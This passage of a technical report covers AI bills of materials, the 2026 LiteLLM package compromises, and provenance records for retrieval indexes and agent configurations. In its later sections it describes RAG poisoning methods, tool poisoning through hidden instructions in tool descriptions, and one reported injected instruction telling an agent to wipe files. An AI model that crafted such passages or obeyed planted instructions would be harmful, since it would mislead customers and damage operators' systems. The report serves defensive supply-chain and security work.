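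Asking a supplier for "an SPDX file" is not specific enough, because SPDX 2 has no special types for models and datasets. Nearly all of the AI fields are also optional in both formats, so a valid file can contain little more than a model's name. Friedman and Leiserson see the main gap as the lack of broad agreement on which fields suppliers should always fill in.

### What every SBOM should contain

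For ordinary software, such an agreement has existed since 2021, when a US agency called the NTIA published the first minimum elements. CISA and its partners replaced that version on July 29, 2026:

| | 2021 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Data fields | 7 | 17 |
| Components to list | Those the product uses directly | All of them, including dependencies of dependencies |
| Digest and licence of each component | Not required | Required, along with the name of the hash function |
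| Who made it | "Supplier", which could mean a distributor | "Producer", the organisation that created the component |
| Missing information | Marked as a known unknown | Marked as either unknown to the author or deliberately withheld |
| Information about the list itself | Author and time | Also a signature, a version, the format, the tool and the stage at which the tool ran |

The wider coverage makes the largest practical difference. Under the 2021 rule, the assistant's SBOM could have listed the agent framework but not LiteLLM. CISA wants customers to be able to conclude that a newly reported flaw doesn't affect them if their SBOM doesn't list the flawed component, which they can do only if the SBOM is complete.

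Separating "unknown" from "withheld" is also useful, because the two call for different responses. If a supplier doesn't know where a component came from, its controls may be weak. If it is withholding the answer, the customer can ask again, and CISA suggests the customer may treat the SBOM as incomplete.

The July document applies to AI software but adds no fields for it. It also lets authors leave out files that aren't code. A model's weights are numbers, not code, so a supplier could follow the document without listing the model.

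### The G7 list for AI

The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group published minimum elements for AI on May 12, 2026. The group consists of cyber agencies from the G7 countries, working with the European Commission. Its list is meant to be used on top of the general elements and has seven clusters:

| Cluster | Elements | Typical contents |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | Author, signature and timestamp of the list, and how components relate |
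| System-level properties | 9 | Components of the system, how data flows between them, intended use |
| Models | 13 | Name, identifier, producer, digest, training methods, licence |
| Dataset properties | 10 | Origin, digest, sensitivity, licence, statistical properties |
| Infrastructure | 2 | Software needed to run the system, and a link to a list of hardware |
| Security properties | 4 | Protective measures, certificates, where to look up known weaknesses |
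| Key performance indicators | 2 | Security test results, uptime, response time |

That makes 50 elements, although Friedman and Leiserson count 48. The relations in the metadata cluster matter most for the support assistant. CISA's general list defines a dependency as a component that another one needs in order to work, but a quantised model doesn't need its original to work. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group also includes the relation "derived from", which covers this case.

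The model digest is less clearly defined. Its definition comes from ordinary software and refers to an executable file, while the example mentions the hash of the weights, the model file or other related files. Two suppliers could both follow this guidance and publish different digests for the same model, one for the weights and one for the whole GGUF file. A search for one digest would then miss the other supplier's entry.

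The list has no element for a system prompt or an agent's permissions. The group considered adding an element for a system's autonomy, which would help people judge how much damage a compromise could do, but left it out because different countries may handle autonomy through other rules. SPDX 3.0 already has a field for autonomy.

The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group describes the elements on the list as not mandatory and open to refinement, though some countries may require parts of them by law.

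### Searching for a compromised package

LiteLLM is a library that gives programs a single interface to many companies' language models. Attackers compromised it twice in 2026, which makes it a good test of how useful bills of materials are. ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise* reports more than 95 million downloads a month. The library often has access to the passwords and keys for every AI service a company uses.

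On March 24, attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, to PyPI. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the files appeared at 10:39 UTC and stayed online for about 40 minutes. Both versions stole credentials. Version 1.82.8 also added a file that ran the malware whenever Python started, even if no program used LiteLLM.

Suppose the company rebuilt the support assistant at 10:55 that day to release a new system prompt. The agent framework accepts any recent version of LiteLLM, so the build fetched 1.82.8 and put it into release 15. Nobody at the company had chosen LiteLLM, and few there would have known the name. LiteLLM specifically warned about indirect installations like this one.

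If the company had stored a BOM for each release, it could have responded in five steps:

1. The security team receives an advisory. Schaumann (2026), in *backdoor in litellm version 1.82.7*, passed one on to a public mailing list the next day, under the identifiers PYSEC-2026-2 and GHSA-5mg7-485q-xm76.
2. A program searches all stored BOMs for `pkg:pypi/litellm` in either malicious version and finds it in one release.
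3. It follows the relations upwards, from LiteLLM to the agent framework, the serving image and the support assistant.
4. The company's deployment records show which servers ran release 15. The BOM doesn't contain this information.
5. The team shuts those servers down, replaces every credential the malware could have reached and rebuilds the image with a clean version.

Without BOMs, the team would have to inspect machines one at a time or search old build logs. LiteLLM published scripts for searching the logs. These would be useful even to a company with good BOMs, because developers' laptops and short-lived test jobs that install the package usually don't have BOMs.

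A BOM wouldn't have stopped the attack. At 10:55 there was no advisory, so an accurate BOM would have listed 1.82.8 as an ordinary component. Pinning, which means installing only an exact version chosen in advance, did protect people. LiteLLM's official container image pinned its dependencies and was unaffected. Forty minutes was long enough to do a lot of damage. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that the security firm Hudson Rock linked a 153 GB archive of data stolen in the March attack to 2,488 corporate domains.

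An SBOM for LiteLLM also wouldn't have shown how the attackers got in. The maintainers believe the route was Trivy, a vulnerability scanner that ran in their release pipeline. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* (2026) dates the compromise of Trivy to March 19, five days before LiteLLM's. Trivy checked the package but wasn't part of it, so the SBOM wouldn't have listed it. A company that wants to find such tools needs a separate inventory of its build pipeline.

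### The second compromise

The October attack was harder to detect. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) confirms that the project's own pipeline published a malicious version on October 21, and traces the attack to a master key that someone had committed to a public repository in May. That version was on PyPI for less than two hours. Container images containing it were available slightly longer, from 11:46 to 14:20 UTC, and one of their tags was "latest".

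If a company's records show only that it runs "litellm, latest", nobody can tell afterwards which image a server downloaded at a given time. A BOM made from the image at deployment, with the image's digest, would identify the image.

A stored BOM also lets a company look up the installed version of a package without using the affected machine. The October malware ran every time Python started, and `pip`, the usual command for listing installed packages, is a Python program. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* reports that the maintainers told users not to run `pip` first on an affected machine, because it would start the malware again.

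Digests and signatures wouldn't have helped with this release because the pipeline had signed the malicious packages, as happened at TanStack in May. But Help Net Security reports that the build records named the source as "Berri-AI/litellm", with a hyphen that the real "BerriAI/litellm" doesn't have. A verifier with access to those records and a rule stating the expected source could have rejected the image before anyone knew of an attack. A BOM generator would most likely have listed the package under its usual name.

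### Showing that a product isn't affected

Most products don't contain any given compromised package, so checking a BOM usually shows that the package is absent. The campaign that hit TanStack also put malware into `mistralai`, a Python package for using the AI company Mistral's models. LiteLLM connects to Mistral, so its users had reason to suspect they were affected. LiteLLM's May *Security Update* (2026) explained that the library contacts Mistral's service directly and never installs the package. A customer with a complete SBOM for LiteLLM could have confirmed that the package was absent without waiting for the notice.

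An SBOM alone would flag a product that contains a vulnerable component, even if the product never runs the faulty part. Producers can add a statement in a format such as VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange), which records whether a known flaw affects the product. CISA recommends combining the two so that security teams don't spend time on harmless matches. The customer then has to trust the producer's assessment.

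### Licences and undeclared changes

A BOM can also reveal a licence problem. In the example, the quantiser offers the support model under Apache-2.0, a permissive licence, but the base model has a custom licence. A program can find this by following every "derived from" relation and comparing the licences of each component and its ancestors with the company's policy. It would flag the base model for a lawyer, who might find that the custom licence forbids some commercial uses. The quantiser can't remove that restriction by listing a different licence on the download page.

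This check is reliable only if the licence information is accurate, and CISA warns that it can be incorrect or fraudulent. The problem is worse for training data, whose licence is usually unknown or withheld.

To find undeclared changes, the company compares the BOMs of two releases. Release 15 was supposed to change only the system prompt:

```
                      RELEASE 14       RELEASE 15
agent configuration   sha256 1f6b...   sha256 8ad0...   expected
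litellm               1.82.3           1.82.8           not declared
embedding model       1.5, 5e07...     1.5, c2d9...     not declared
support model         a41f...          a41f...          unchanged
```

The embedding model has the same version number, but its digest has changed. Under the 2021 minimum elements, which didn't include digests, the two lists could have been identical on this line.

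The LiteLLM line is the only point in the March case where a BOM might have helped before the advisory. A reviewer could have asked why a change to a prompt also changed a library. But a rebuild often updates many libraries at once, and a reviewer who sees 30 such lines every week will probably approve them. The comparison works much better if the company pins its dependencies, because any unexpected line is then a real exception.

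### How accurate the lists are

A missing component is more dangerous than a missing BOM, because the company will conclude that it is safe. Suppose 12 of the company's systems contain a compromised package, and each BOM has a 90% chance of listing it. The chance that the search finds all 12 is:

```
0.9^12  =  about 0.28
```

This assumes that the errors are independent, which they probably aren't. If the same tool made all 12 lists and can't recognise the package, the search will find none of them.

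Generators miss components for several reasons. A tool that reads only the declared requirements will omit anything the build added. A library copied into the source code has no package name to detect, so CISA suggests listing such code as if it were a separate component. Many AI programs also download a model when they first start. If the support assistant fetched its embedding model this way, a tool that examined the container image would not find it.

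In the July document, CISA and its partners write that better tools now allow recipients to expect accurate data. They give no measurements to support this, and they put checks of accuracy and completeness outside the document's scope. They suggest running a second tool on the finished program to look for components the SBOM doesn't list. That can be worthwhile, especially if the second tool uses a different method, but both tools can make the same mistake.

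The AI entries will probably be less complete than the software entries. A generator can read a library's version from the installed files, but it must take most facts about a model from what the publisher wrote. For most of the quantised models that Liu and Tsai examined, a tool that relied on the model card would have to record the release of the quantisation program as unknown.

Friedman and Leiserson point out that hashing can be hard for very large datasets, or for a collection of documents in a shared repository. If the contents keep changing, the BOM has to record which version the model used.

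### Fields that are hard to measure

Allan Friedman, who led CISA's work on SBOMs until July 2025, likes much of the G7 list but finds many of its clusters "hard to measure or even hard to define" across organisations, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance*.

Two suppliers could both write "protection against prompt injection" (hidden instructions in the text a model reads) under the "security controls" element, when one might have a tested filter and the other a sentence in the system prompt. A customer's program can't do much with these entries, though it can compare two digests. The performance cluster has a similar problem, since uptime and response time change constantly and are little evidence of what the system contains.

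In their memo, Friedman and Leiserson also object that a voluntary list can't serve as a baseline. This is the weaker criticism, because CISA's general elements don't create requirements either, and customers can still write them into contracts. The G7 list is difficult to use in a contract because parts of it are vague.

The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group presents its list as a first step and its examples as illustrations, which is reasonable for a first version. Meanwhile, a company can require the fields that a program can check, such as identifiers, versions and digests, and accept the rest as background information.

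Friedman and Leiserson propose 21 fields for officials to consider, 12 about datasets and 9 about models. They admit that four of the dataset fields (original sources, lineage, country of origin and processing history) still need work before anyone can standardise them. For example, a dataset collected from websites around the world has no single country of origin.

### Suppliers who won't disclose

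Many of the largest AI companies treat their training data and their models' lineage as trade secrets. Friedman and Leiserson acknowledge that some of the most relevant fields will therefore be empty for the most widely used models. They would keep the fields anyway and have suppliers mark the gaps explicitly. They hope that visible gaps, together with pressure from customers, will gradually change what companies disclose.

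The first half of this argument is convincing. A company that sees "withheld" at least knows which information is missing, and can test the model more thoroughly or choose another. The second half is more doubtful. If every leading supplier withholds the same information, customers can't reward a supplier for disclosing it, and withholding it may become normal.

Suppliers may be more willing to answer a narrower question. For example, a European company might want to know whether a supplier collected its training data under a data protection law. Friedman and Leiserson suggest that the company could ask for a signed assurance or an outside assessment on that one point. The supplier could then answer without disclosing its list of sources.

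### Lists nobody reads

A common complaint about SBOMs is that suppliers produce them to satisfy a customer, who then files them away. The G7 agencies partly agree, stating that an SBOM for AI is not enough by itself to improve security and that organisations have to connect it to vulnerability scanners and security advisories. In the LiteLLM example, the team avoided inspecting servers by hand because a program searched the BOMs.

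However, people don't have to read the lists if a program does. This already works reasonably well for software, because advisories for Python packages use standard names and version numbers that a program can match. There may be no equivalent advisory for a backdoored model. A researcher might announce the discovery in a blog post, using whatever name the download page gave the model.

Friedman and Leiserson argue that collecting BOMs also makes contracts easier to enforce. A customer can fairly easily check whether a supplier has delivered a well-formed list. If the customer later finds a component that the list omitted, the omission may itself be a breach of contract, which would avoid a long argument about whether the supplier was careful enough.

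A BOM also describes only a system's components. It can't record what an agent does at a given moment, what text the agent has just retrieved or how a remote server has changed since yesterday.

### Why suppliers would produce them

The supplier pays to compile a BOM, but the customer gets most of the benefit. Friedman and Leiserson describe a market in which buyers can't easily see the quality of the components they buy. A supplier that carefully checks its models and data therefore looks much like one that doesn't, and has little commercial reason to keep checking. A BOM would let buyers see some of the difference between them.

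They consider two ways to establish AI-BOMs and find problems with both. Experts could first agree on what an AI-BOM should contain, but without customers demanding one, the work could drag on as an academic exercise. Governments and large customers could instead demand AI-BOMs immediately, but each would probably ask for something different, and suppliers facing many incompatible forms would have good reason to oppose AI-BOMs altogether.

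One proposal is to introduce AI-BOM requirements in stages. Contracts would first require suppliers to keep an internal inventory and answer questions about it, such as whether a product contains LiteLLM 1.82.8, while a working group agrees on the minimum elements of an AI-BOM. Contracts would later require a full AI-BOM. The payment card industry already requires companies that handle card data to keep this kind of software inventory. From December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers of digital products to have an ordinary SBOM.

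In the first stage, customers don't see the supplier's internal inventory, so they have to take the supplier's word that it exists and is good enough, a weakness the memo admits. The threat of legal action for false claims helps only if the contract is specific. The memo gives no figures for what an AI-BOM costs to produce or how much time it saves in an incident, both of which a supplier would want when deciding whether to invest in one.

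Even if the memo's model legislation passed, new government contracts might not require an AI-BOM for about two years, because the legislation gives officials 540 days to finalise the minimum elements and another 180 to put them into procurement rules.

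## Evidence for a retrieval index

In the example AI-BOM, the support assistant's index over 20,000 product documents was one line with a date and a digest. A team can use that line to check whether a server holds the expected index, but not to find out which document caused a wrong answer, who supplied it or which other documents arrived with it. The index also changes every night, and because the company builds it in-house, no outside publisher can vouch for it.

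### How a document becomes searchable

A program builds the index in five steps, and a change at any of them can change the assistant's answers:

| Step | What the program does | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Collect | Copies each document from its source | Source, supplying account, time, version, digest of the file, access label |
| Clean | Converts the file to plain text and removes menus and page headers | Converter version and settings, digest of the cleaned text |
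| Split | Cuts the text into passages | Splitter version, passage length and overlap, each passage's parent document and position |
| Embed | Runs the embedding model on each passage | Digest of the embedding model, number format |
| Store | Writes passages and embeddings to a database and prepares them for searching | Database version, type of search structure and its settings, ingestion batch |

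The splitter settings should be recorded because changing the passage length from 400 words to 300 changes nearly every passage, even if no one edits a document. The splitter also has to copy each document's access label, which specifies who may read it, to every passage. Otherwise, the assistant might quote an internal price list to a customer.

The choice of embedding model matters even more. In *On The Reproducibility Limitations of RAG Systems*, Wang, Tallent and colleagues (2025) searched the same 5,000 documents with three embedding models and compared the top 50 results for 100 questions. On average, the results from any two models had only 43% to 54% of documents in common. If the company swaps the embedding model, the assistant will receive different evidence for the same question.

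A lineage record ties these details to a single passage. For the index in release 14, one record could look like this, with invented values:

```
passage            returns-policy, part 3      sha256  c81e...
parent document    returns-policy, version 12  sha256  0b7f...
source             documentation system
supplied by        documentation team
access label       public
ingestion batch    2026-03-23, 02:00 UTC
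splitter           version 4.1, 400 words, overlap 50
embedding model    1.5                         sha256  5e07...
embedding          384 numbers, 32-bit         sha256  f92a...
```

In *Bounded Provisional Visibility*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) attach a similar but shorter list to every embedding: document, source and version, batch, embedding model version, parent and an identifier. They use it to remove everything from one source or batch without rebuilding the index.

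No standard defines such a record. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group defines elements for a dataset's digest and provenance and lists databases as system components, but it has no element for passages, embeddings or search structures. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) still treats tracking provenance through splitting, embedding and indexing as a task for future systems and notes that current vector databases carry little information about trust. A company can design its own record, but a customer's program will need extra work to read it.

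### Documents, passages and the search structure

The word "index" covers three objects, and any of them can be wrong while the others are intact.

The source documents are ordinary files, so a digest or a signature from the team that wrote them works as it does for a model file. The passages and their embeddings need separate evidence because someone with write access to the database can alter them without changing a document. An attacker could rewrite a passage, or alter only its embedding so that the passage is retrieved for unrelated questions. The lineage record therefore has separate digests for the passages and the embeddings.

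The search structure exists because comparing a question with every embedding takes too long in a large collection. *Modular and Efficient Approximate Nearest Neighbors Search with Vectorium and kANNolo* (Martinico, Nardini and colleagues, 2026) describes two common types. An inverted file (IVF) groups the embeddings into clusters and searches only the clusters closest to the question. A hierarchical navigable small world (HNSW) graph links each embedding to some of its neighbours, and a search follows these links towards the question. Both types are faster than comparing the question with every embedding, but slightly less accurate.

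If an embedding loses its incoming links in an HNSW graph, it stays in the database but searches stop finding it. A safety warning could disappear from the assistant's answers this way, even though the digests of all documents, passages and embeddings would still match. With a few hundred thousand passages, the company can test for this by running sample questions through both the HNSW index and a slower, exact search, and investigating large differences between the results.

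Researchers have proposed stronger evidence for databases that another firm operates. In *Authenticated Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search in Outsourced Vector Databases* (2026), the data's owner signs a digest that covers the search graph, and with each result the operator returns a proof that lets the client retrace the search. *V3DB* (2026) uses zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a calculation followed the rules but don't reveal all of its data. Such proofs can expose an operator who skips steps, picks favourable results or answers from an old copy of the index. However, an operator can still refuse to produce a proof, and both systems remain research designs.

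### What a rebuild can reproduce

To check an index by re-derivation, a second team would repeat the five steps from the recorded inputs. How closely the result can match the original depends on the object being rebuilt.

Cleaning and splitting are text processing, so the same programs with the same settings should give the same passages, byte for byte. Embeddings involve the rounding that makes training runs hard to repeat, but when Wang, Tallent and colleagues ran three embedding models in eight configurations, five times each, they got identical numbers every time within a configuration. Moving from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers shifted the embeddings by a distance of about 0.0006, which would hardly affect a search but would change every digest. The researchers used a single computing platform, so a rebuild on different hardware might not match either.

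The search structure is the hardest part to reproduce. An HNSW graph links each new embedding to ones already present, so insertion order affects the graph. *The Impacts of Data, Ordering, and Intrinsic Dimensionality on Recall* (2024) found that insertion order can also affect how many of the true nearest neighbours a search returns. If several processor threads insert embeddings at once, small differences in timing can change the order. IVF indexes can also vary between builds because they usually start from randomly chosen clusters.

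Wang, Tallent and colleagues rebuilt several kinds of index with fixed random seeds in FAISS, a widely used search library, and got the same ranked results in all five runs. They didn't compare the files, so the bytes may have differed. *ParlayANN* (2023) describes a deterministic way to build graph indexes in parallel by inserting embeddings in batches and avoiding locks between threads. The company can compare documents and passages exactly, and can do the same for embeddings in a fixed environment. Unless it builds the search structure with a method like ParlayANN's, it can compare rebuilt structures only by their results. It can still sign the structure it built and check that each server loads that file.

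### One root digest for all passages

A single digest over a file of all the passages would identify the whole set, but the company would have to process everything again to check one passage. A Merkle tree, the structure that Sentry uses for model weights, avoids this. Here the bottom digests come from the passages' lineage records, and the one at the top is the root. With four passages:

```
                root = H(AB, CD)
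               /                \
      AB = H(A, B)          CD = H(C, D)
       /       \             /       \
      A         B           C         D
```

To prove that passage C is in the set, someone supplies D and AB. The verifier hashes C with D to get CD, hashes AB with CD, and compares the result with the signed root. The proof needs one digest for each level of the tree:

```
about a million passages     2^20 = 1,048,576, so 20 levels
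size of a SHA-256 digest     32 bytes
size of the proof            20 x 32 = 640 bytes
```

Each bottom digest should cover the whole lineage record, because otherwise someone could change an access label without changing the root. The program should also mark passages and pairs of digests differently before hashing them, so that nobody can present a pair as a passage. *MutMem* (2026), a design for AI agents' long-term memory, does this by putting a different byte in front of each kind. The signature on the root should also cover the build settings, as it does in *MerkleSpeech* (2026), a similar scheme for speech recordings.

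Suppose the company updates its returns policy, which splits into ten passages, and every document has its own branch of the tree. The program hashes the ten new records, combines them in nine steps, and recomputes the 15 levels above that branch. This takes 34 hashes, compared with about 400,000 to rebuild a tree over 200,000 passages. The other 19,999 branches stay the same. But adding one sentence at the top of the policy can shift the text across every later split, so all ten passages may change. A reviewer should therefore compare the two versions of the document rather than the passages.

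Deleting a document also changes the root, but the signature on the old root remains valid for the old index. A server that still holds last month's copy would pass a check that accepts any signed root, so the company also has to record which root is current. As with Sharif's tree of training documents, an ordinary proof can't show that a passage is gone. *AlDBaran* (2025), a design for blockchains, uses each entry's key to fix its position, so a proof can trace the path to where an entry would be and show that it isn't there.

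Restoring a backup can bring back a deleted document. Xu and colleagues recommend keeping a record of each deletion, called a tombstone, for as long as any copy of the deleted item exists, and applying it whenever anyone restores or rebuilds the index.

Some designs protect each passage separately. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) proposes signing every passage's digest together with its embedding, time and author, and *Provably Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) uses a hash that depends on a secret key. These methods detect an edited passage. Detecting that someone has deleted a passage or restored an old version requires a signed root, because every signature or hash left in the index is still valid.

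*TrustRAG* (2026) describes Proof-Carrying Answers, a protocol by Shukla and Joshi. The protocol attaches both a signature and a Merkle proof to every retrieved passage and withholds any claim whose supporting passages fail the check.

### Poisoning by insertion

In RAG poisoning, an attacker adds text to the index so that the assistant gives a chosen answer to a chosen question. The attacker does not change the language model or the embedding model, so all the evidence about those files remains valid.

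*PoisonedRAG* (2024) showed that only five malicious passages for each target question, in a database of millions, produced the attacker's answer 90% of the time. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reduced the number to one passage per question. According to *ToxicRAG* (2026), that passage describes the correct answer as outdated and the attacker's answer as current. ToxicRAG's own attack adds a story about how the facts changed and cites several supposedly independent authorities.

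Such a passage aimed at the support assistant might claim that the returns window went from 30 to 90 days in March, and that the legal and customer service teams had confirmed it. An origin check would block the passage if the attacker had no approved way to submit documents. Naming those teams wouldn't help the attacker, because the check depends on which account supplied the file.

The attack papers provide little evidence on how well such checks work, since most begin with the poisoned text already in the database. *DenialRAG* (2026), for example, tests five defences, all of which act after the poisoned document has entered. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) includes a check on entry and gives weight to a passage's origin. It cut attack success from 79% to 1% on 100 questions. But it combines three layers of checks, so the drop can't be attributed to origin evidence alone, and the 1% was measured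 against attackers who hadn't adapted to the defence.

Yingyan He (2026), in *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases*, tested origin evidence by itself. This master's thesis used official UK building guidance and LightRAG, a system that retrieves passages and also builds a graph of the things they mention. One defence was a filter that drops any passage whose document isn't in a manifest of approved digests. Another checked each answer against the evidence it cited and withheld answers it couldn't confirm. The test had 72 poisoned questions and 78 clean ones, each asked three times:

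| Defence | Attack success | Poisoned questions refused | Poisoned questions answered correctly | Clean questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7% | 0% | 42% | 90% |
| Manifest filter | 2.3% | 0% | 86% | 92% |
| Answer check | 4.6% | 72% | 5% | 15% |
| Both | 0% | 77% | 19% | 32% |

Judged only by attack success, using both defences is the best choice, but the assistant then refuses most questions under attack and answers only a third of the clean ones correctly. The manifest filter did far better overall. It didn't have to recognise false statements because it dropped every document outside the manifest.

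The thesis found a gap in the filter by testing it with a genuine amendment to the guidance. When the amendment was missing from the index, the system answered 3 of 20 questions about it correctly. When the amendment was in the index but not in the manifest, the filter should have kept it out, but the system answered 17 correctly. LightRAG had copied the amendment's wording into graph descriptions that had no link to the source document. Poisoned text can also reach the model through such descriptions, as the amendment's wording did in 14 of the 16 questions where the thesis could trace it.

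Summaries, graph entries and any other text that a program derives from the documents therefore need their own lineage records. Applying the manifest before indexing is also safer, because it keeps unapproved text from reaching the programs that write summaries.

An attack's measured success depends heavily on the scoring rule. In the thesis, an attack similar to PoisonedRAG succeeded on 22% of questions under a rule that required the answer to give the false value and omit the correct one, but the correct value disappeared from about 60% of the answers. In a separate test with invented amendment notices, all 18 answers presented the false value as current, but the same rule counted none as successes because they also mentioned the old value. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, similarly found that the scoring rule can change the ranking of defences, and that a defence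 can introduce the attacker's answer where it hadn't appeared before.

### False documents from approved sources

An approved source can also supply a false document, and the evidence of its origin will still be accurate. Someone on the documentation team might change the returns window in a document from 30 days to 90, by mistake or on purpose, and submit the new version in the normal way. It would have a valid signature and be listed in the manifest.

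*RAGShield* (Patil, 2026) argues formally that an insider with a valid signing key succeeds as often against a signature check alone as against no defence. Filters that look for unusual embeddings don't help much either, because embeddings capture a passage's topic far better than its numbers. Changing a tax deduction in a passage from $15,000 to $65,000 left its embedding with a similarity of 0.9998 to the original, where 1 means identical.

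Patil's alternative extracts each amount from a document and compares it with the same amount elsewhere in the collection. It caught all 430 altered figures in a test on US tax guidance, while a filter based on embeddings missed 82%. The test favoured the method, however, because Patil altered only amounts that appeared in at least two places, and 113 of the 199 distinct amounts in the collection appeared in only one. In a separate test, three of seven evasion methods got past the extraction step.

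For the support assistant, origin evidence is still useful, though mostly after the fact. The lineage record shows which account supplied the new policy, and a reviewer can use the digest of the previous version to find the changed number quickly. The company could require a second person to approve documents that set prices or customers' rights, where a small edit can be expensive.

Lineage records also limit how much the company has to remove. In a test by Xu and colleagues, deleting everything from the affected source removed all the poisoned items but also about 83% of the clean ones. Deleting the affected batch removed 43% of the clean items, and deleting only the poisoned items removed no clean ones. The narrowest option is safe only if the team knows exactly which items are poisoned. If the attacker had the source's password, the team should delete everything from that source and readmit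 documents as it checks them.

### An index that changes every hour

Suppose the company starts updating the index every hour. If a test team approves it on Monday morning, the servers will be running a version 24 updates newer by Tuesday morning. Koch wants each piece of evidence to list the changes that would invalidate it. Adding a single document would invalidate an approval of the whole index.

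A small update may leave most answers unchanged. When Wang, Tallent and colleagues added about 2,000 documents to an index of 8,000, roughly 20% of the original top 50 results dropped out, and the rest kept their order. An hourly update would normally be much smaller. But the poisoning experiments show that one new passage can determine the answer to one question, so a small average change is weak evidence that an update is safe.

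The company can approve three different things:

| | Signed snapshot | Admission of each document | Approval of the ingestion pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| What someone approves | The root digest of a tested index | One version of one document | The programs, settings and permitted sources |
| What it can expose | Any passage added, changed or removed since the test | A document that nobody approved | An index from an altered program or a new source |
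| What it misses | A false document that the tests didn't detect | Faults in later steps, such as a lost access label | A false document from a permitted source |
| Work with hourly updates | Up to 24 test runs a day | One check for each new or changed document | None until the pipeline changes |

The company has to decide whether a document becomes searchable before or after its check. Xu and colleagues compared the options on 600 newsgroup posts with six poisoned items, while checks were running behind. With no checks, searches returned poisoned items 49 times (the median of five runs). Making documents searchable while they waited for a check reduced this to 34, and hiding any document still unchecked after one second reduced it to 7. Hiding documents until they passed reduced it to zero, but clean documents then took 6.3 seconds to appear.

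These counts assume that the check is always right. The detector that Xu and colleagues built caught 125 of 128 poisoned texts of the kind it was designed for, but only 4 of 64 of another kind. It also rejected about a fifth of the clean documents.

A support assistant can wait six seconds, or even an hour, for a new product manual, so hiding documents until they pass is the better choice here. A deadline makes more sense for something like a news feed, where a late document has little value.

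None of the three approvals is enough alone for an hourly index, but the company can combine them. It can approve the pipeline at each release, admit documents one at a time, and have the pipeline sign a new root after every update. As with the malicious TanStack packages, that automatic signature shows only which pipeline produced the index, so the company should still run its test questions on a recent snapshot every night. If a test fails, the team can return to the last snapshot that passed, apply the tombstones for documents removed since then, and use the two roots' lineage records to list every passage that changed between them.

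## Evidence for an agent configuration

The agent configuration is the smallest artefact in the support assistant and would fit on a few printed pages, whereas the model file takes up 3.5 GB. But the configuration determines whether the assistant can issue a refund, how large the refund can be and who has to approve it. A developer can change any of these settings in a text editor.

### What the configuration holds

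Suppose the company makes two additions for release 16. It installs a skill for handling returns, and it sends the hardest questions to a larger model that another firm hosts. Suppose also that the remote tool server belongs to a courier and tracks parcels. The configuration then has seven parts:

| Part | In the support assistant |
|---|---|
| System prompt | Standing instructions on tone, refunds and topics to avoid |
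| Models and settings | The 4-bit support model, the hosted model, and settings such as how much the answers may vary |
| Company tools | The name, description and input schema of each of the three tools |
| Remote tool server | The courier's address and the tool definitions its server sends |
| Skills | A folder of instructions and scripts for returns |
| Permissions | The refund limit, and which tools need a person's approval |
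| Memory | Notes the agent saves about a customer's earlier requests |

An input schema lists the values a tool accepts, such as an order number and an amount. Most remote tool servers use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard Anthropic introduced in late 2024 for connecting models to tools. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) describes how the connecting program forwards the server's tool descriptions to the model and runs the calls the model selects.

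A skill is a folder with a file of written instructions and, optionally, scripts. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, trace skills to October 2025, when Anthropic added them to its coding agent, Claude Code. A skill's scripts typically run on the user's machine with all the user's privileges.

### Why plain text works like code

The description of the refund tool might read: "Refund an order. Call only after the returns policy confirms that the customer is eligible." If someone deletes the second sentence, the refund program stays the same, but the model has one less instruction to check the policy first and will probably approve more refunds. Developers read the description as documentation, but it is also part of the model's input, along with the system prompt, and affects what the model does.

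An attacker can hide instructions in a tool description, which is called tool poisoning. The security firm Invariant Labs warned about it in April 2025. Attackers can also put instructions in other text that an agent reads. Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* (2026) describes how a malicious contribution to Amazon Q's code editor extension contained instructions for the agent to wipe the user's files and cloud resources.

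Text is harder to check than code. According to the security firm Noma Security, as reported by Help Net Security, defenders can log what goes into a tool and what comes out, but once a skill's text has reached the model, they can only guess which instruction led to which action. A reviewer therefore can't determine the effect of a new sentence by reading it, so the company has to test it and record the result with the digest of the exact text tested.

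Permissions differ from instructions in the system prompt because an ordinary program enforces them. If the refund program rejects anything over 50 euros, no prompt can make it pay 500, but the model may ignore a limit that appears only in the system prompt.

Permissions also need their own review. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) reports that an earlier comparison of skill scanners observed that a skill with harmless content can still be risky if it grants too much authority. A search for malicious text won't find that risk. Combinations of permissions matter too. Noma found that half of the MCP servers able to communicate externally also handled untrusted input and had access to sensitive data. The support assistant has all three properties, because customers write to it, the order tool returns personal details and the courier receives whatever the model sends. A reviewer who approved each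 permission separately could easily miss the combined risk.

### A manifest for the support assistant

A configuration manifest pins each part by its digest or, where there is nothing to hash, by the most exact name available. The values here are invented, except that the support model has the same digest as in the AI-BOM:

```
AGENT CONFIGURATION, RELEASE 16

system prompt                    sha256  3b7e...
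support model                    sha256  a41f...
hosted model                     large-model-2026-08-14   (no digest)
model settings                   sha256  c05d...
tool: look up order              sha256  71aa...
tool: open ticket                sha256  e6f0...
tool: issue refund               sha256  52c8...
courier's server                 address                  (no digest of its code)
  definitions of 2026-10-26      sha256  09b4...
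skill: returns, 4 files          sha256  d31f...
permissions                      sha256  8e67...
memory rules                     sha256  f412...
```

The digest of each company tool covers the tool's description, its schema and the program that runs it. The skill's digest covers every file in its folder. The company then signs the digest of the whole manifest.

Now suppose one developer deletes the second sentence of the refund description and another raises the refund limit from 50 to 500:

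```
                       BEFORE            AFTER
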